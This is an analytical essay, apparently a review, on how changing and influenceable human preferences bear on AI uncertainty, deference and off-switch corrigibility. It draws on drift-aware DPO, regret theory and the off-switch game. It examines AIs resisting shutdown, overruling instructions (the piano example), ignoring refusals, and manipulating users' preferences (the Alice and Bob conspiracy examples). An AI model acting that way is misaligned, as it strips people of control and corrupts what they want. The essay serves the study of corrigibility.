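One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so ten bits multiply them by 1,024. An AI that allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of change per period therefore needs about 10 bits of evidence to consider a change as likely as not. Each of Ann's choices still shifts the robot's odds by a factor of 9, or about 3.2 bits. After years of coffee, three teas in a row bring the odds that she now prefers tea almost to even, and a fourth raises them to about 8 to 1.

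More frequent change does not always mean more uncertainty. When H, the chance that the preference flips from one day to the next, is 0.5, yesterday's preference is no guide to today's, and Glaze and colleagues' ideal observer gives the past no weight. When H is 0.95, the preference nearly always flips, so an observer who knows yesterday's preference can predict today's with 95% confidence, the same as when H is 0.05.

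People can learn roughly how often to expect changes. Glaze and colleagues had 48 participants judge which of two triangles had produced a star. The source switched at rates between 0.05 and 0.95, which participants were not told. The rates that best explained their choices correlated with the true rates at 0.72. An AI could presumably do at least as well, which raises the question of whether a long stable period would convince it that change was impossible.

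Drifting preferences need not keep an AI uncertain. Suppose that an AI starts by treating every value of H, the chance of a change in each period, as equally likely between 0 and 1, and that it can tell whether a change has happened. After *n* periods without one, it should put the probability of a change in the next period at 1/(*n* + 2). If each period is a day, the AI would need about 10 bits of evidence to consider a change as likely as not after 1,000 stable days, and about 20 bits after a million (more than 2,700 years). Each doubling of the stable period adds only one bit. An AI that starts with H = 0, however, will never consider a change possible, whatever evidence it gets.

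### Whether thirty bits would be enough

An AI might be able to recover even if its designers left changing preferences out of its model. RogerDearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, argued this in a December 2025 comment on the LessWrong post *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Suppose a "fully updated" AI gets about 30 bits of evidence that people want to shut it down and seem frightened for good reason. Either a one-in-a-billion coincidence has happened or the AI's hypotheses are incomplete, and he thinks a good reasoner would find the second far more plausible. It would start looking for new explanations, including "Maybe what humans value just changed."

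Thirty bits of evidence multiplies the odds by about a billion. An AI that already allowed for change would need that much only if it thought the chance of a change in any period was about one in a billion. If the periods were days, it would expect to wait nearly three million years for a change. The higher threshold hardly matters for Ann's drinks, since four teas supply more than 10 bits and ten supply 30, but it could matter a great deal for shutdown. If people try to shut down a well-behaved AI on one occasion in 1,000, and always try when something is wrong, one attempt gives the AI about 10 bits of evidence that something is wrong. It would need three independent attempts to reach 30 bits, and repeated attempts by the same frightened people are hardly independent.

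The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. Suppose the AI assigns a prior probability of one in a thousand to people being confused and one in a million to their values having changed, and that either would certainly make them try to shut it down. Confusion then stays a thousand times more likely than changed values, however often they try. RogerDearnaley allows for this by supposing that the people don't appear to be confused, but this means the AI must be able to tell confusion from changed values. His proposal also needs more than Bayes' rule, which can only shift probability between hypotheses the AI already has. Designers would have to give the AI a way to notice when all its hypotheses fit the evidence badly and to come up with better ones.

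He also argues from the martingale property, by which a Bayesian's expected future probability equals its present one, so it can never expect its confidence to rise on average. This is correct, but it does not follow, as he claims, that the next update is as likely to be down as up. If the robot is 90% sure that Ann prefers coffee, there is an 82% chance that her next answer will raise its confidence to about 99% and an 18% chance that it will lower it to 50%. The average is still 90%. The property also holds for a robot that assumes her taste is fixed, and that robot's uncertainty still disappears over time.

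In response to the problem of fully updated deference, RogerDearnaley accepts that the AI's deference has limits. It would keep listening to people who corrected it for good reasons, but not to people who expected "the right to keep changing our mind indefinitely." But people whose preferences drift will keep changing their minds indefinitely. An AI can learn from each reversal if it expects drift; otherwise, it may conclude that these people are answering at random.

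### Learners that assume preferences are fixed

A robot that assumes Ann's taste is fixed gives all her past ratings equal weight. After 1,000 ratings, it moves its estimate about a thousandth of the way toward each new rating. The robot that allows for random steps in her taste moves its estimate about a tenth of the way, as in the first row of the table, no matter how many ratings it already has.

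Suppose that θ falls by 1 overnight after those 1,000 ratings and then stays constant. Ignoring random errors, the robot that allows for drift corrects half of the resulting error in its estimate within a week and 90% within 23 days. The other robot needs another 1,000 days to correct half. It also doesn't detect the change. It calculates the variance of its estimate as 0.001, so an error of 1 would be more than 30 standard deviations.

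Gradual drift is just as bad for this robot. With *q* = 0.01, the average of 1,000 daily ratings has an actual error variance of about 3.3, over 3,000 times the robot's estimate. Drift therefore renews an AI's uncertainty only if the AI's model allows for it. Otherwise the AI stays confident as it becomes less accurate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for training language models. People compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the ones they preferred while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. Standard DPO treats a comparison from three years ago the same as one from yesterday. If people have changed their minds in between, it treats the disagreement as random error.

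*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) modifies DPO to allow for drift. Each comparison carries a date, and its weight in training shrinks by a constant factor with every time step since then. In some experiments the factor was 0.95, so the weight halved about every 14 steps.

They tested this on Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, using drift they created themselves. One test used survey questions about global issues, with answers that shifted over 100 time steps from typical American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The modified method correctly predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, against about 55% for methods that ignored drift. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference to standard DPO. In another test, the preferences switched suddenly from one automated judge's to another's. When most preferences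 reversed shortly before the end, the modified method was ahead by as much as 20 percentage points. When nothing changed, it did no worse than standard DPO.

These results show that correcting for drift is practical if the dates are known, but because the drift was simulated, they cannot show how much real preferences move. Son and colleagues train the model once and then deploy it unchanged, so it will fall behind if preferences keep drifting. Their method estimates what people want now more accurately, but it doesn't measure how wrong that estimate may be. With regular retraining, an assistant trained this way could track people's preferences fairly well and still not represent any uncertainty that would lead it to ask them anything.

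The later paper *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies similar ideas over a much shorter period. It treats the user's intent as shifting during a single long conversation and gives less weight to older turns. A request from an hour ago may be out of date even if the user's values haven't changed in years, so a good assistant will need to track several kinds of change that happen at different speeds.

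### What theory says about the long run

In the random-step model, the robot never stops being uncertain, but the model assumes that preferences change in a particular way. Researchers have found more general limits in online learning, where a learner makes a long series of decisions and gets feedback as it goes.

Researchers usually measure a learner's performance by regret, which is how far it falls short of some benchmark. Suppose Ann prefers coffee for 500 days and then tea for 500 days. A robot that always serves coffee has no regret if the benchmark is the best robot that never changes its drink. Dynamic regret compares it with a robot that knows her preference every day, so its regret is 500 wrong drinks. Dynamic regret is more useful here because people hope the AI will keep up with what they want.

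No learner can have low dynamic regret if preferences can change arbitrarily at every step. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, therefore introduced a variation budget, which limits the total change over T periods but not when or how it happens. They showed that some learner can make its average regret per period shrink to zero if the budget grows more slowly than T, but that no learner can guarantee this if the budget grows in proportion to T.

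Ann's random steps fall on the second side of the threshold. They average about 0.08 in size, so her taste moves a total of about 80 units in 1,000 days and 800 in 10,000. If her steps shrink with time as described earlier, the total grows with the square root of time and reaches only about 16 in 10,000 days. Besbes and colleagues note that the drifting problems studied with Kalman filters, the standard engineering tool for models with random steps like Ann's, typically have a budget that grows in proportion to time.

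The threshold makes the third premise more exact: unpredictable change must continue at a steady rate. Steady change alone isn't enough, because these are worst-case results. If Ann strictly alternated between wanting tea and coffee, the total change would grow in proportion to time, but the robot would soon predict her perfectly.

Below the threshold, drift still makes learning slower. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, study a learner that uses only its most recent *w* observations. Some of its error comes from noise, which a longer window averages out, and some from drift, which a longer window makes worse because the older observations describe preferences that have since changed. When a single number describes the preference and B is the variation budget, the regret is at most of the order of

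*w*B + T/√*w*

With T = 1,000 and B = 1, and ignoring constants, a window of 25 gives 25 + 200 = 225, a window of 100 gives 100 + 100 = 200, and a window of 400 gives 400 + 50 = 450. With the best window, regret grows as B^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Cheung and colleagues prove that no method can beat this growth rate in the worst case.

Son and colleagues divide the error of their modified DPO into a learning error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy comparisons, and a tracking error, which comes from old comparisons that reflect old preferences. For a given amount of drift, their bound on the regret shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas bounds for fixed preferences typically shrink with the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times. The bound also grows with the square root of the drift budget, so more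 years of data may not improve it if preferences drift enough in those years.

Newer results mostly extend this picture to other settings. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) infers investors' attitudes to risk from the portfolios they choose. Its bound is perhaps the simplest, a constant times √T plus another constant times the total drift D. Averaged over T periods, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, but the second is proportional to D/T, which stays the same if investors keep changing at a steady rate. The bound in *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) likewise has separate terms for drift and estimation error.

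Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, describe a further source of delay that is specific to how people train language models. Because DPO holds a model near its reference model, an out-of-date reference keeps pulling the model back towards old behaviour. Their analysis separates this bias from the learning error, and their method replaces the reference when a candidate scores better without departing too far from the current one. The main terms of their bound have the same form as those in Cheung and colleagues' bound, so with the best choice of window, both bounds grow at the same rate. Jeon and colleagues state that the theorem covers an idealised version of the problem and does not guarantee anything about training a full language model. Their experiments used automatic scores in place of human preferences.

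Many of these results assume that the learner knows the variation budget, but nobody knows it for human preferences. Cheung and colleagues handle this by dividing time into blocks, trying different windows and learning which works best, but their guarantee weakens to a growth rate of B^(1/4) × T^(3/4). For a family of problems in which an option improves once, Zhang proves that no single method can match the best performance for every budget. The loss grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of periods per option. An AI that must learn how changeable people are will therefore sometimes adapt too slowly or waste effort checking for changes that haven't happened.

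Like Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, Cheung and colleagues also assume that nothing the learner does can change the preferences.

An AI can also have low regret without knowing what people want. If coffee is the better choice for every value of θ that the robot considers plausible, the robot can serve coffee with no regret and remain quite unsure how much Ann likes it. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) notes that most work on making decisions under drift does not recover the objective behind those decisions, and that few researchers have studied how to recover changing preferences with guarantees.

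Averages can also hide the moments when correction matters most. If Ann's preferences change once in thirty years and the robot takes a week to notice, that week adds almost nothing to its average regret. But during that week the robot could still do something she cannot undo.

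## Whether renewed uncertainty is a reason to defer

Even if changing preferences keep an AI uncertain, the AI may have no reason to let people decide. Asking a person is useful only if they know something the AI doesn't, their answer could change what the AI does, and the AI has no easier way to find out. The first and fourth premises of the argument from changing preferences assume that these conditions hold.

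### How much a person's decision is worth

As an illustration, suppose Ann's robot usually makes coffee and is considering tea this morning. Let U be how much better tea would be for her than coffee, and suppose that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. If the robot decides alone, it makes tea when *m* is positive and coffee otherwise, which is worth max(*m*, 0). If it asks and Ann always answers correctly, she gets tea exactly when U is positive. The gain from deferring is therefore

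E[max(U, 0)] − max(*m*, 0), where E[max(U, 0)] = *m*Φ(*m*/*s*) + *s*φ(*m*/*s*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *x*, and φ(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*.

In the random-step model, drift kept the variance of the robot's belief at 0.095 even after a rating, so *s* is about 0.31. If *m* is 0.1, asking is worth 0.1 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.38 = 0.18, which is 0.08 more than making tea without asking. A robot that could predict 99% of the variance in Ann's steps would have an *s* of about 0.1. The table compares the two robots and subtracts 0.01 for the delay that asking causes.

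| Expected advantage of tea, *m* | Uncertainty, *s* | Gain from asking | Gain after delay cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.007 | −0.003 | Make tea |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.000000005 | −0.01 | Make tea |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | −0.002 | Make tea |

Without the penalty for delay, asking is better in every row, as the off-switch result predicts. With the penalty, the robot asks only in close cases. It asks when *m* is within about 0.45 of zero if *s* is 0.31, and within about 0.09 if *s* is 0.1. In the first row, the robot makes tea even though there is still a 5% chance that Ann would rather have coffee.

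Drift in a person's preferences gives the robot a reason to ask again from time to time. Suppose Ann tells it that her liking for tea is exactly 0.5, and her taste then drifts in daily steps of about 0.1. If we count only the benefit on the day it asks, asking again becomes worth the delay after 12 days. If her answer had been 0.1, it would be worth asking again after two days.

Small delays matter much less when the stakes are high. If the values of U were a thousand times larger, the gain in the first row would be 7, and losing 0.01 to delay would be trivial. Bell curves also give very little probability to disasters. If drift leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that people now regard a generally good plan as a disaster worth −100, asking them avoids an expected loss of 0.1, even if the AI is otherwise sure of the plan. Renewed uncertainty is therefore a better reason to ask about drastic plans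 than about minor choices such as drinks.

Designers could make an AI assume that people's preferences drift more than they do, so that it asks more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine a similar idea, in which a designer makes a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. The added uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

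### When the person's answer may be wrong

The table assumes that Ann's answer is always right. But in the random-step model, her ratings have a typical error of 1, about three times the robot's. If her yes or no is as unreliable as her ratings, then when *m* is 0.1, doing what she says is worth only about 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 from making tea without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula that explains this. The gain from deferring is *s*² times how strongly the person's choice responds to U, minus the size of *m* times the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Here the two terms are about 0.036 and 0.046, so the robot loses about 0.01 by deferring. Deferring would be better only if the typical error in Ann's decision were below about 0.8, or below about 0.17 if *m* were 0.5.

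The robot could also hear Ann's answer and then decide for itself. Her "no" would lower its estimate of U only from 0.1 to about 0.02, so it would make tea anyway. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses this difference between listening and deferring to criticise the off-switch result. In its example, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it considers the booking equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, the robot does better by booking without asking. At 2%, listening to her still does no harm, but the robot will book the hotel whatever she says.

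Alice's answer might mislead the robot because it misheard her, she lied, or she has deceived herself. Neth accepts that ignoring her can be sensible if the robot's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from designers' mistakes, and if her answers can mislead the robot, its obedience depends on its designers having given it a good prior.

Changing preferences make a good prior harder to specify, because it must include how often people change. Suppose that serving the right drink does as much good as serving the wrong one does harm. The robot should follow a refusal only if it estimates that a change of taste is more likely than a slip. In the earlier model of sudden changes, Ann has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching each day and slips one time in ten. After years of seeing her choose coffee, the robot would therefore ignore a single refusal.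 It would follow one only after about 112 days without seeing her choose a drink.

The robot would obey the first refusal if the harm of going ahead wrongly were more than 111 times the benefit of going ahead rightly. If its designers had set the rate of change ten times too low, that threshold would be over 1,100. So an AI that expects people to change can have good reason to obey them about drastic actions even when it thinks they are probably mistaken, but a modest error in its model could remove that reason.

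The fourth premise is that people know their new preferences better than the AI does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) helps make this more precise by separating how often people approve good plans from how often they stop bad ones. Its method works for any belief the AI might have about the plan. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20 because people's preferences have changed, and that a stopped plan is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 7 on average. If people wrongly stop one good plan in ten, deferring is worth more than 7 only if they stop more than 45% of the bad ones. People who are slow to notice that their own preferences have changed might not manage that.

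The AI may also know things about the world that people don't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues in which private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist being shut down. Suppose Ann refuses coffee because her doctor put the chance that it harms her at 40%, and the robot has just read a correction that puts it at 5%. With the values used earlier, coffee is now worth 9 to her and tea 7. The robot should tell her, but if it couldn't reach her in time, it would lose 2 by respecting her refusal. If her tastes can change too, the robot has to work out whether a refusal reflects the outdated warning or a new dislike of coffee.

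### The cost of keeping an AI informed

In the original off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about the plan. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot forms that belief. The person knows her own tastes and sends the robot a message consisting of a set of her choices. The robot learns from these and then acts, does nothing or defers. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only a single best guess about her tastes never deferred. Robots that kept a range of possibilities sometimes did, including those that calculated their uncertainty only approximately.

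Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens if communication carries a penalty. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. They conclude that people who value the off switch should avoid penalising messages to the robot.

In the game Benavoli and colleagues study, the person sends her choices only once, before the robot acts. They leave repeated versions to later work. If her preferences drift, her message goes out of date, and sending a new one would help the AI but would also take her more effort. An AI that serves someone for decades could become a nuisance if it asked about everything that might have changed, and she might reasonably tell it to stop asking.

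They find that honesty is the person's best policy because the robot is trying to help her, but repetition also complicates this result. They note an exception for someone who knows in advance that she will mistakenly reject the robot's plan. She may do best to mislead the robot into underrating the plan too. Changing preferences create a similar exception. If Ann expects to start wanting tea tomorrow and her robot assumes that tastes are fixed, she may get better service by claiming today that she already wants tea.

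### Options that people cannot rank

Suppose Ann asks the robot to find her a flat, and it finds two. The first is 6 points better on cost and 5 points worse on location than the second. She gives cost and location equal weight on average, but the weight on cost varies by about 0.1 from day to day. She prefers the first flat whenever that weight is above 5/11, which is about 68% of the time. On other days she prefers the second, although nothing she cares about has changed.

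A robot that assumes a person has a single fixed ranking of her options will treat reversals in her choices as mistakes and trust her less. In their paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person looks error-prone in this way if someone forces her to choose between options she can't rank. A robot that is certain of her tastes will then always avoid her supervision. They point out that companies usually train language models on such forced choices.

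A robot that expects drift can make the opposite mistake and treat every reversal as a change of mind. It can tell changes of mind from other reversals the same way it tells drift from random slips, by checking whether Ann's answers become less alike as the time between them grows.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't rank two options. Then a robot helping a rational person never has an option that is clearly better than deferring. This is weaker than the original result, because deferring may not be clearly better than the other options either. It does suggest a reason to defer that would remain however much the robot learned. If no fact about Ann settles which flat is better for her, the robot can't discover one by studying her, and it seems right that she should choose. But that reason comes from the view that people should make such choices themselves, and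 it would apply equally if her preferences never changed.

### AIs that would rather not know

Neth also objects that an AI may not want to learn about people's preferences. The theorem that free information can't hurt in expectation assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but both assumptions could fail.

An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes may turn down free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An agent may also do this if it uses a range of probabilities because it has too little information to settle on one. Neth thinks designers might have good reasons to build such agents, since many people are cautious in these ways and may want their AI to be cautious too.

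An AI may also doubt that it will update correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. Neth argues that if an AI gives any probability to updating wrongly, it should sometimes refuse free information. This shows that free information is not guaranteed to be worth having, but it doesn't show how often an AI should refuse it. An AI that makes small errors might still gain from asking nearly every question.

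In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues reply to several criticisms much like Neth's. They argue that people can have imprecise preferences even if the AI learns about those preferences with ordinary probabilities, and that approximate updating is better than ignoring uncertainty. These are good reasons to build uncertain AIs, but they don't restore the guarantee. Benavoli and colleagues accept that how an AI should keep updating in a changing world remains an open problem.

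That problem is central once preferences change. An AI tracking a changing preference must keep valuing new information indefinitely, rather than only until it has learned enough about a fixed one. Updating can also become much harder. If Ann has one of two fixed tastes, the AI has two possibilities to consider, but if she can switch between them every day, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 days. Simple models, such as the one for sudden changes, avoid listing every history, but a realistic model of a person may not allow such shortcuts.

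The theorem also assumes that learning leaves the decision-maker's utility function unchanged. Neth points out that this could be false if the robot's proposal changes what Alice wants, but he sets that complication aside.

### Watching people instead of obeying them

One objection is that an AI could learn about new preferences by watching people, without letting them decide anything. Yudkowsky raises the same possibility in his objection to the off-switch game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the person being the robot's only source of information.

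Drift doesn't answer this objection, because an AI can keep watching for as long as people keep changing. Suppose that observing Ann for free would reduce the robot's *s* from 0.31 to 0.1. When *m* is 0.1, the robot would gain about 0.073 from observation alone, out of the 0.08 that a perfect answer is worth. Asking could add only the remaining 0.007 or so, which is less than the loss from delay, so on average the robot would do better to watch and not ask.

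The best reply is that some changes in preference appear in what people say or refuse before they appear in the rest of their behaviour. Someone may decide that eating meat is wrong while they still have a freezer full of it. A patient may stop wanting a treatment weeks before the next appointment. Habits, contracts and lack of money can keep behaviour the same after preferences have changed. People may also have never faced anything like the plan the AI is considering, so the AI would have no relevant behaviour to observe.

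In these cases an AI can learn something from a refusal that it could not have learned by watching people's ordinary behaviour, so it has a reason to announce its plans and let people object. But an AI can record an objection and then overrule it, as Neth's robot does when it books the hotel. Deferring means letting the objection settle the matter, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how reliable objections are and how much harm the AI could do by ignoring one. People might also stop objecting if it never made any difference, and the AI would then lose the information. That gives the AI some reason to obey more often than it would if it considered each decision alone, though probably not every time.

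### Uncertainty about the future

Ann usually knows what she wants to drink now but may have little idea what she will want next year. If she told the robot her exact taste today, and her taste then changed in random steps of about 0.1 a day, her taste next year would have a standard deviation of about 1.9. She would be as uncertain about it as the robot, so asking her today what she will want then would not help.

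It is better to wait and let her choose later, which is possible only if the options still exist. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied how people choose between sets of options when they will later pick one item from the set. Someone who knew their future taste would value a set only for its best item, so combining two sets could never be better than having the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combination to be strictly better, and showed that someone who chooses this way, and never considers a set worse than a part of it, acts as if uncertain about their future tastes.

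Suppose Ann is equally likely to want tea or coffee tomorrow, and the right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. A kitchen stocked with only one of them is worth 7 to her on average, but a kitchen with both is worth 10. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to a long series of choices, including the case where future tastes depend on current ones, as they do when preferences drift.

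Keeping options open can conflict with obeying current instructions. Suppose Ann hasn't played her piano for years and tells the robot to give it away. The extra space is worth 3 to her. Storing the piano would free the same space but cost 1, and having kept it would be worth 20 if she wanted to play again. The robot, which has studied many lapsed pianists, estimates a 20% chance of that, so it values giving the piano away at 3 and storing it at 3 − 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 6. Ann thinks the chance is only 2%, which makes storage worth 2.4 to her, so she prefers to give the piano away.

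If the robot tells Ann its estimate, she may change her mind. If she doesn't, the robot can satisfy her expected preferences over time only by disobeying her. This conflict exists because her preferences can change. If both were sure that she would never want to play again, storage would be worth only 2 and the robot would do as she asked. Drift therefore gives the robot more reason to ask what she wants now, but can give it less reason to follow an instruction that would be hard to reverse. The robot may be right about the piano, but an AI with a bad model of how people change could use the same reasoning to overrule them on far more important decisions.

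People don't always want more options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to allow people to sometimes prefer commitment. Someone trying to stop drinking may ask the robot to keep wine out of the house and to ignore any later request for it. If the robot treats that later request as an ordinary change in preferences, it will bring the wine.

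Dekel and colleagues also show that, within their model, an observer can infer the future preferences someone thinks they may have from how they choose between sets of options. So an AI could learn what changes Ann expects without asking her to describe them. But her expectations may be wrong. Ahn and Sarver compare how people choose between sets of options with what they later pick, and show when the two match and when people completely overlook a taste they turn out to have. An AI that kept records of both could learn which changes Ann tends to miss, and might then predict her future preferences better than she can.

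An AI that permanently disabled its off switch would take an option away from people who may need it later, so uncertainty about their future preferences is a reason to leave the switch working. But if people told the AI to delete itself, the same uncertainty would be a reason to resist, since they might want the AI back. A temporary shutdown is much easier to reconcile with keeping people's options open because they can turn the AI on again.

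## When an AI gains from changing what people want

The fifth premise of the argument from changing preferences is that the AI does not control the changes. Most of the models described so far assume this. But a household robot can choose which drinks Ann tries, and a video site chooses what its users see for hours a day. Preferences are influenceable if an AI's actions can change them. Russell warned that an AI may gain from this influence by making people easier to satisfy.

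*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) gives a careful account of when an AI gains from changing what people want. It introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant learned that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about their health than when it nags them to eat well. So it soothes Alice's worries and helps her order fast food. She ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

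### A model in which the reward can change

The usual model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which is like an assistance game without the human player. The AI takes an action *a* in state *s*, the world moves to a state *s*′ with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*, and a reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores the step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps that count towards the total reward.

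An MDP has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions and call the result a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of cognitive states that the person could be in
- a set A of actions available to the AI
- a transition function T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state
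- a reward function R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each cognitive state θ

The transition function is what makes preferences influenceable, because θ′ can depend on *a*. If it never did, the model would describe preference drift.

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how they evaluate what the AI does, such as their beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues define someone's reward function in a given state, roughly, as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them in that state. They would rather not count a change of belief as a change of reward, but they doubt that any method will fully separate the two. So if Ann's robot falsely told her that coffee was ruining her health, and its learning method could not distinguish fear of coffee from dislike of it, the lie would count as changing her reward function. This makes the fifth premise harder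 to satisfy, since an AI can often change what people believe even when it can't change what they ultimately want.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Ann's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, does not avoid the difficult choice. Today's Ann and next year's Ann may disagree about what the robot should do today or next year, and someone has to decide whose judgement counts at each step. Once they have decided, they can rewrite the DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP, but doing so doesn't help them decide.

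### What counts as influence

To say that an AI changed someone's preferences, we need to know how those preferences would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI can follow a policy of doing nothing, π₀. Under this policy, the person goes through a possibly random sequence of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁, … The probability distribution over these sequences, P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀), is the natural reward evolution.

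A policy π influences the reward if it leads to a different distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal by that objective changes how a person's preferences develop. An AI that fully succeeds at such an objective will therefore influence that person's preferences.

This definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a tutor that gets a child interested in chemistry is influencing the child's reward. It also covers side effects. If designers rewarded an AI only for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happened to change people's preferences, there would be an incentive under this definition even though the AI gained nothing from the change. Earlier definitions excluded such cases. But the word "every" makes the definition strict. Suppose a robot has two equally good ways to make breakfast,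 and one of them gradually makes Ann fonder of tea. The robot has no influence incentive, because it could use the other method and still be optimal, but it might still use the one that changes her.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob has two possible cognitive states and an AI system has two possible actions. At each step, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original preferences at the next step, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. The table gives the reward for each action.

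| Bob's preferences at the time | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI judges each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. The AI maximises the expected value of

R_θ₀(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + R_θ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + R_θ₂(*s*₂, *a*₂, *s*₃) + …

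up to the horizon. This may seem reasonable, since the Bob who lives through each moment seems the best judge of it. It is also close to what happens when a company trains a recommender system to maximise total engagement over time, because each click reflects what the user wanted when they clicked.

At the first step Bob still has his original preferences, so showing him conspiracy theories scores −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, and showing him more scores +100. The total is then zero, still worse than the 20 from doing nothing. The third step adds another 100, which makes influence the better choice.

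| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

So for any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The AI predicts his reactions accurately throughout, including that he would hate the first video. It shows him that video anyway because he will love the rest once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

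Bob's original preferences, applied to all ten steps, would give the influence a score of −1,000 and doing nothing a score of 100. The conspiracy theorist's preferences, applied to the same steps, would give the influence 1,000 and doing nothing −1,000. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

The rewards and transitions alone don't justify siding with the original Bob, though most readers will. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants it to continue. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone must be relying on something outside the model, such as the view that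 exercise brings out Diana's better self and conspiracy theories don't bring out Bob's.

One defence of the real-time objective is that, if the rewards are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This assumes that −100 from one Bob and +100 from the other are on the same scale, and that a life is as good as the sum of its moments. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the objective overrides a preference the person holds both before and after being influenced. Before, the person scores the AI doing nothing at 5 and influencing them at 0. Afterwards, they score the same actions at 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective favours influence, which the person never prefers, because it makes them score everything higher.

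Another possible reply is that −100 is too mild. If Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, he should give the first video a far worse score, in proportion to how long he would stay one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the original Bob would then be choosing his score to outweigh the later Bob's, and the later Bob could respond by raising his own, and so on without end. That seems a little unfair to Bob, who might sincerely regard losing his present outlook as a disaster. Even if he sincerely scored the first video at −10,000, though, influencing him would still produce more total reward once the horizon reached 113 steps. He needs a way to object to the change itself, but the reward functions in a DR-MDP score actions and states of the world, not moves from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people express such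 preferences explicitly.

### Why a long enough horizon makes influence pay

Bob's case is an instance of a more general result, Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1. The theorem applies to DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions, where nothing happens by chance. In these DR-MDPs, the person starts with the reward function θ_old and can change only to θ_new. The change is permanent and occurs only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach.

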